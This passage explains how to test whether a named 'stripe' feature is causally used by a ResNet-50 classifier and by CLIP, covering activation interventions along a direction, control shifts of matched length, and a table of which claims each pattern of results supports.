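The last test asks whether the ResNet-50 uses the feature. Let $x$ be its activations for a photo of a plain horse, and let $a$ be the score of a matched zebra photo. The researcher raises the horse's score to $a$ and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged:

$$x' = x + \frac{a - x^\top d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d .$$

The rest of the network then processes $x'$. If it uses the feature to recognise zebras, its score for "zebra" should rise relative to its score for "horse". Lowering the stripe score of a zebra photo should have the opposite effect. For comparison, the researcher applies shifts of the same length taken from the differences between pairs of plain photos. If those change the result as much, the network is reacting to the size of the shift.

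In the last layer before the output, the result of this experiment can be calculated from the weights. The score of a category with weight vector $c$ changes by $(a - x^\top d)(c^\top d)/\lVert d \rVert^2$. An earlier layer provides a stronger test because several nonlinear layers follow it, but testing it requires a separate alignment map and repeating the other tests at that layer.

The best direction for reading a feature may also be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one unit responds to stripes plus lighting and another only to lighting. The best readout for stripes subtracts the second from the first. Adding stripes to a photo changes only the first unit, but moving along the readout direction $d$ changes both. The researcher should therefore repeat the intervention using the average difference between matched striped and plain images, scaled to produce the same change in score.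 An effect that appears only along $d$ may come from activations that no real photo produces.

To claim that stripes play the same role in CLIP, a researcher has to intervene there too, in a layer before the output. The researcher must first find and test a stripe feature in that layer. CLIP's output space is unsuitable because moving an image vector towards "striped" there changes its match with "zebra" by an amount that depends mainly on the two text vectors.

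The table shows what different combinations of results would justify:

| Result for "striped" | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| The direction fails on new photos, but a probe succeeds | The encoder contains stripes, but the transferred direction is wrong |
| It passes on new photos but fails on separated images | It can sort similar photos, but the name is wrong |
| It passes both, but changing it has no more effect than other shifts | The name fits, with no evidence that the classifier uses the feature |
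| It passes both, and changing it specifically affects "zebra" | The name fits, and the classifier uses the feature for zebras |
| Matching interventions in CLIP have the same effect | The feature plays the same role in both models for that output |

These claims apply only to one name, one layer and the companions tested. Someone who tests a hundred names this way should expect a few to pass by chance, and should retest the successful names on photos that weren't used to select them.
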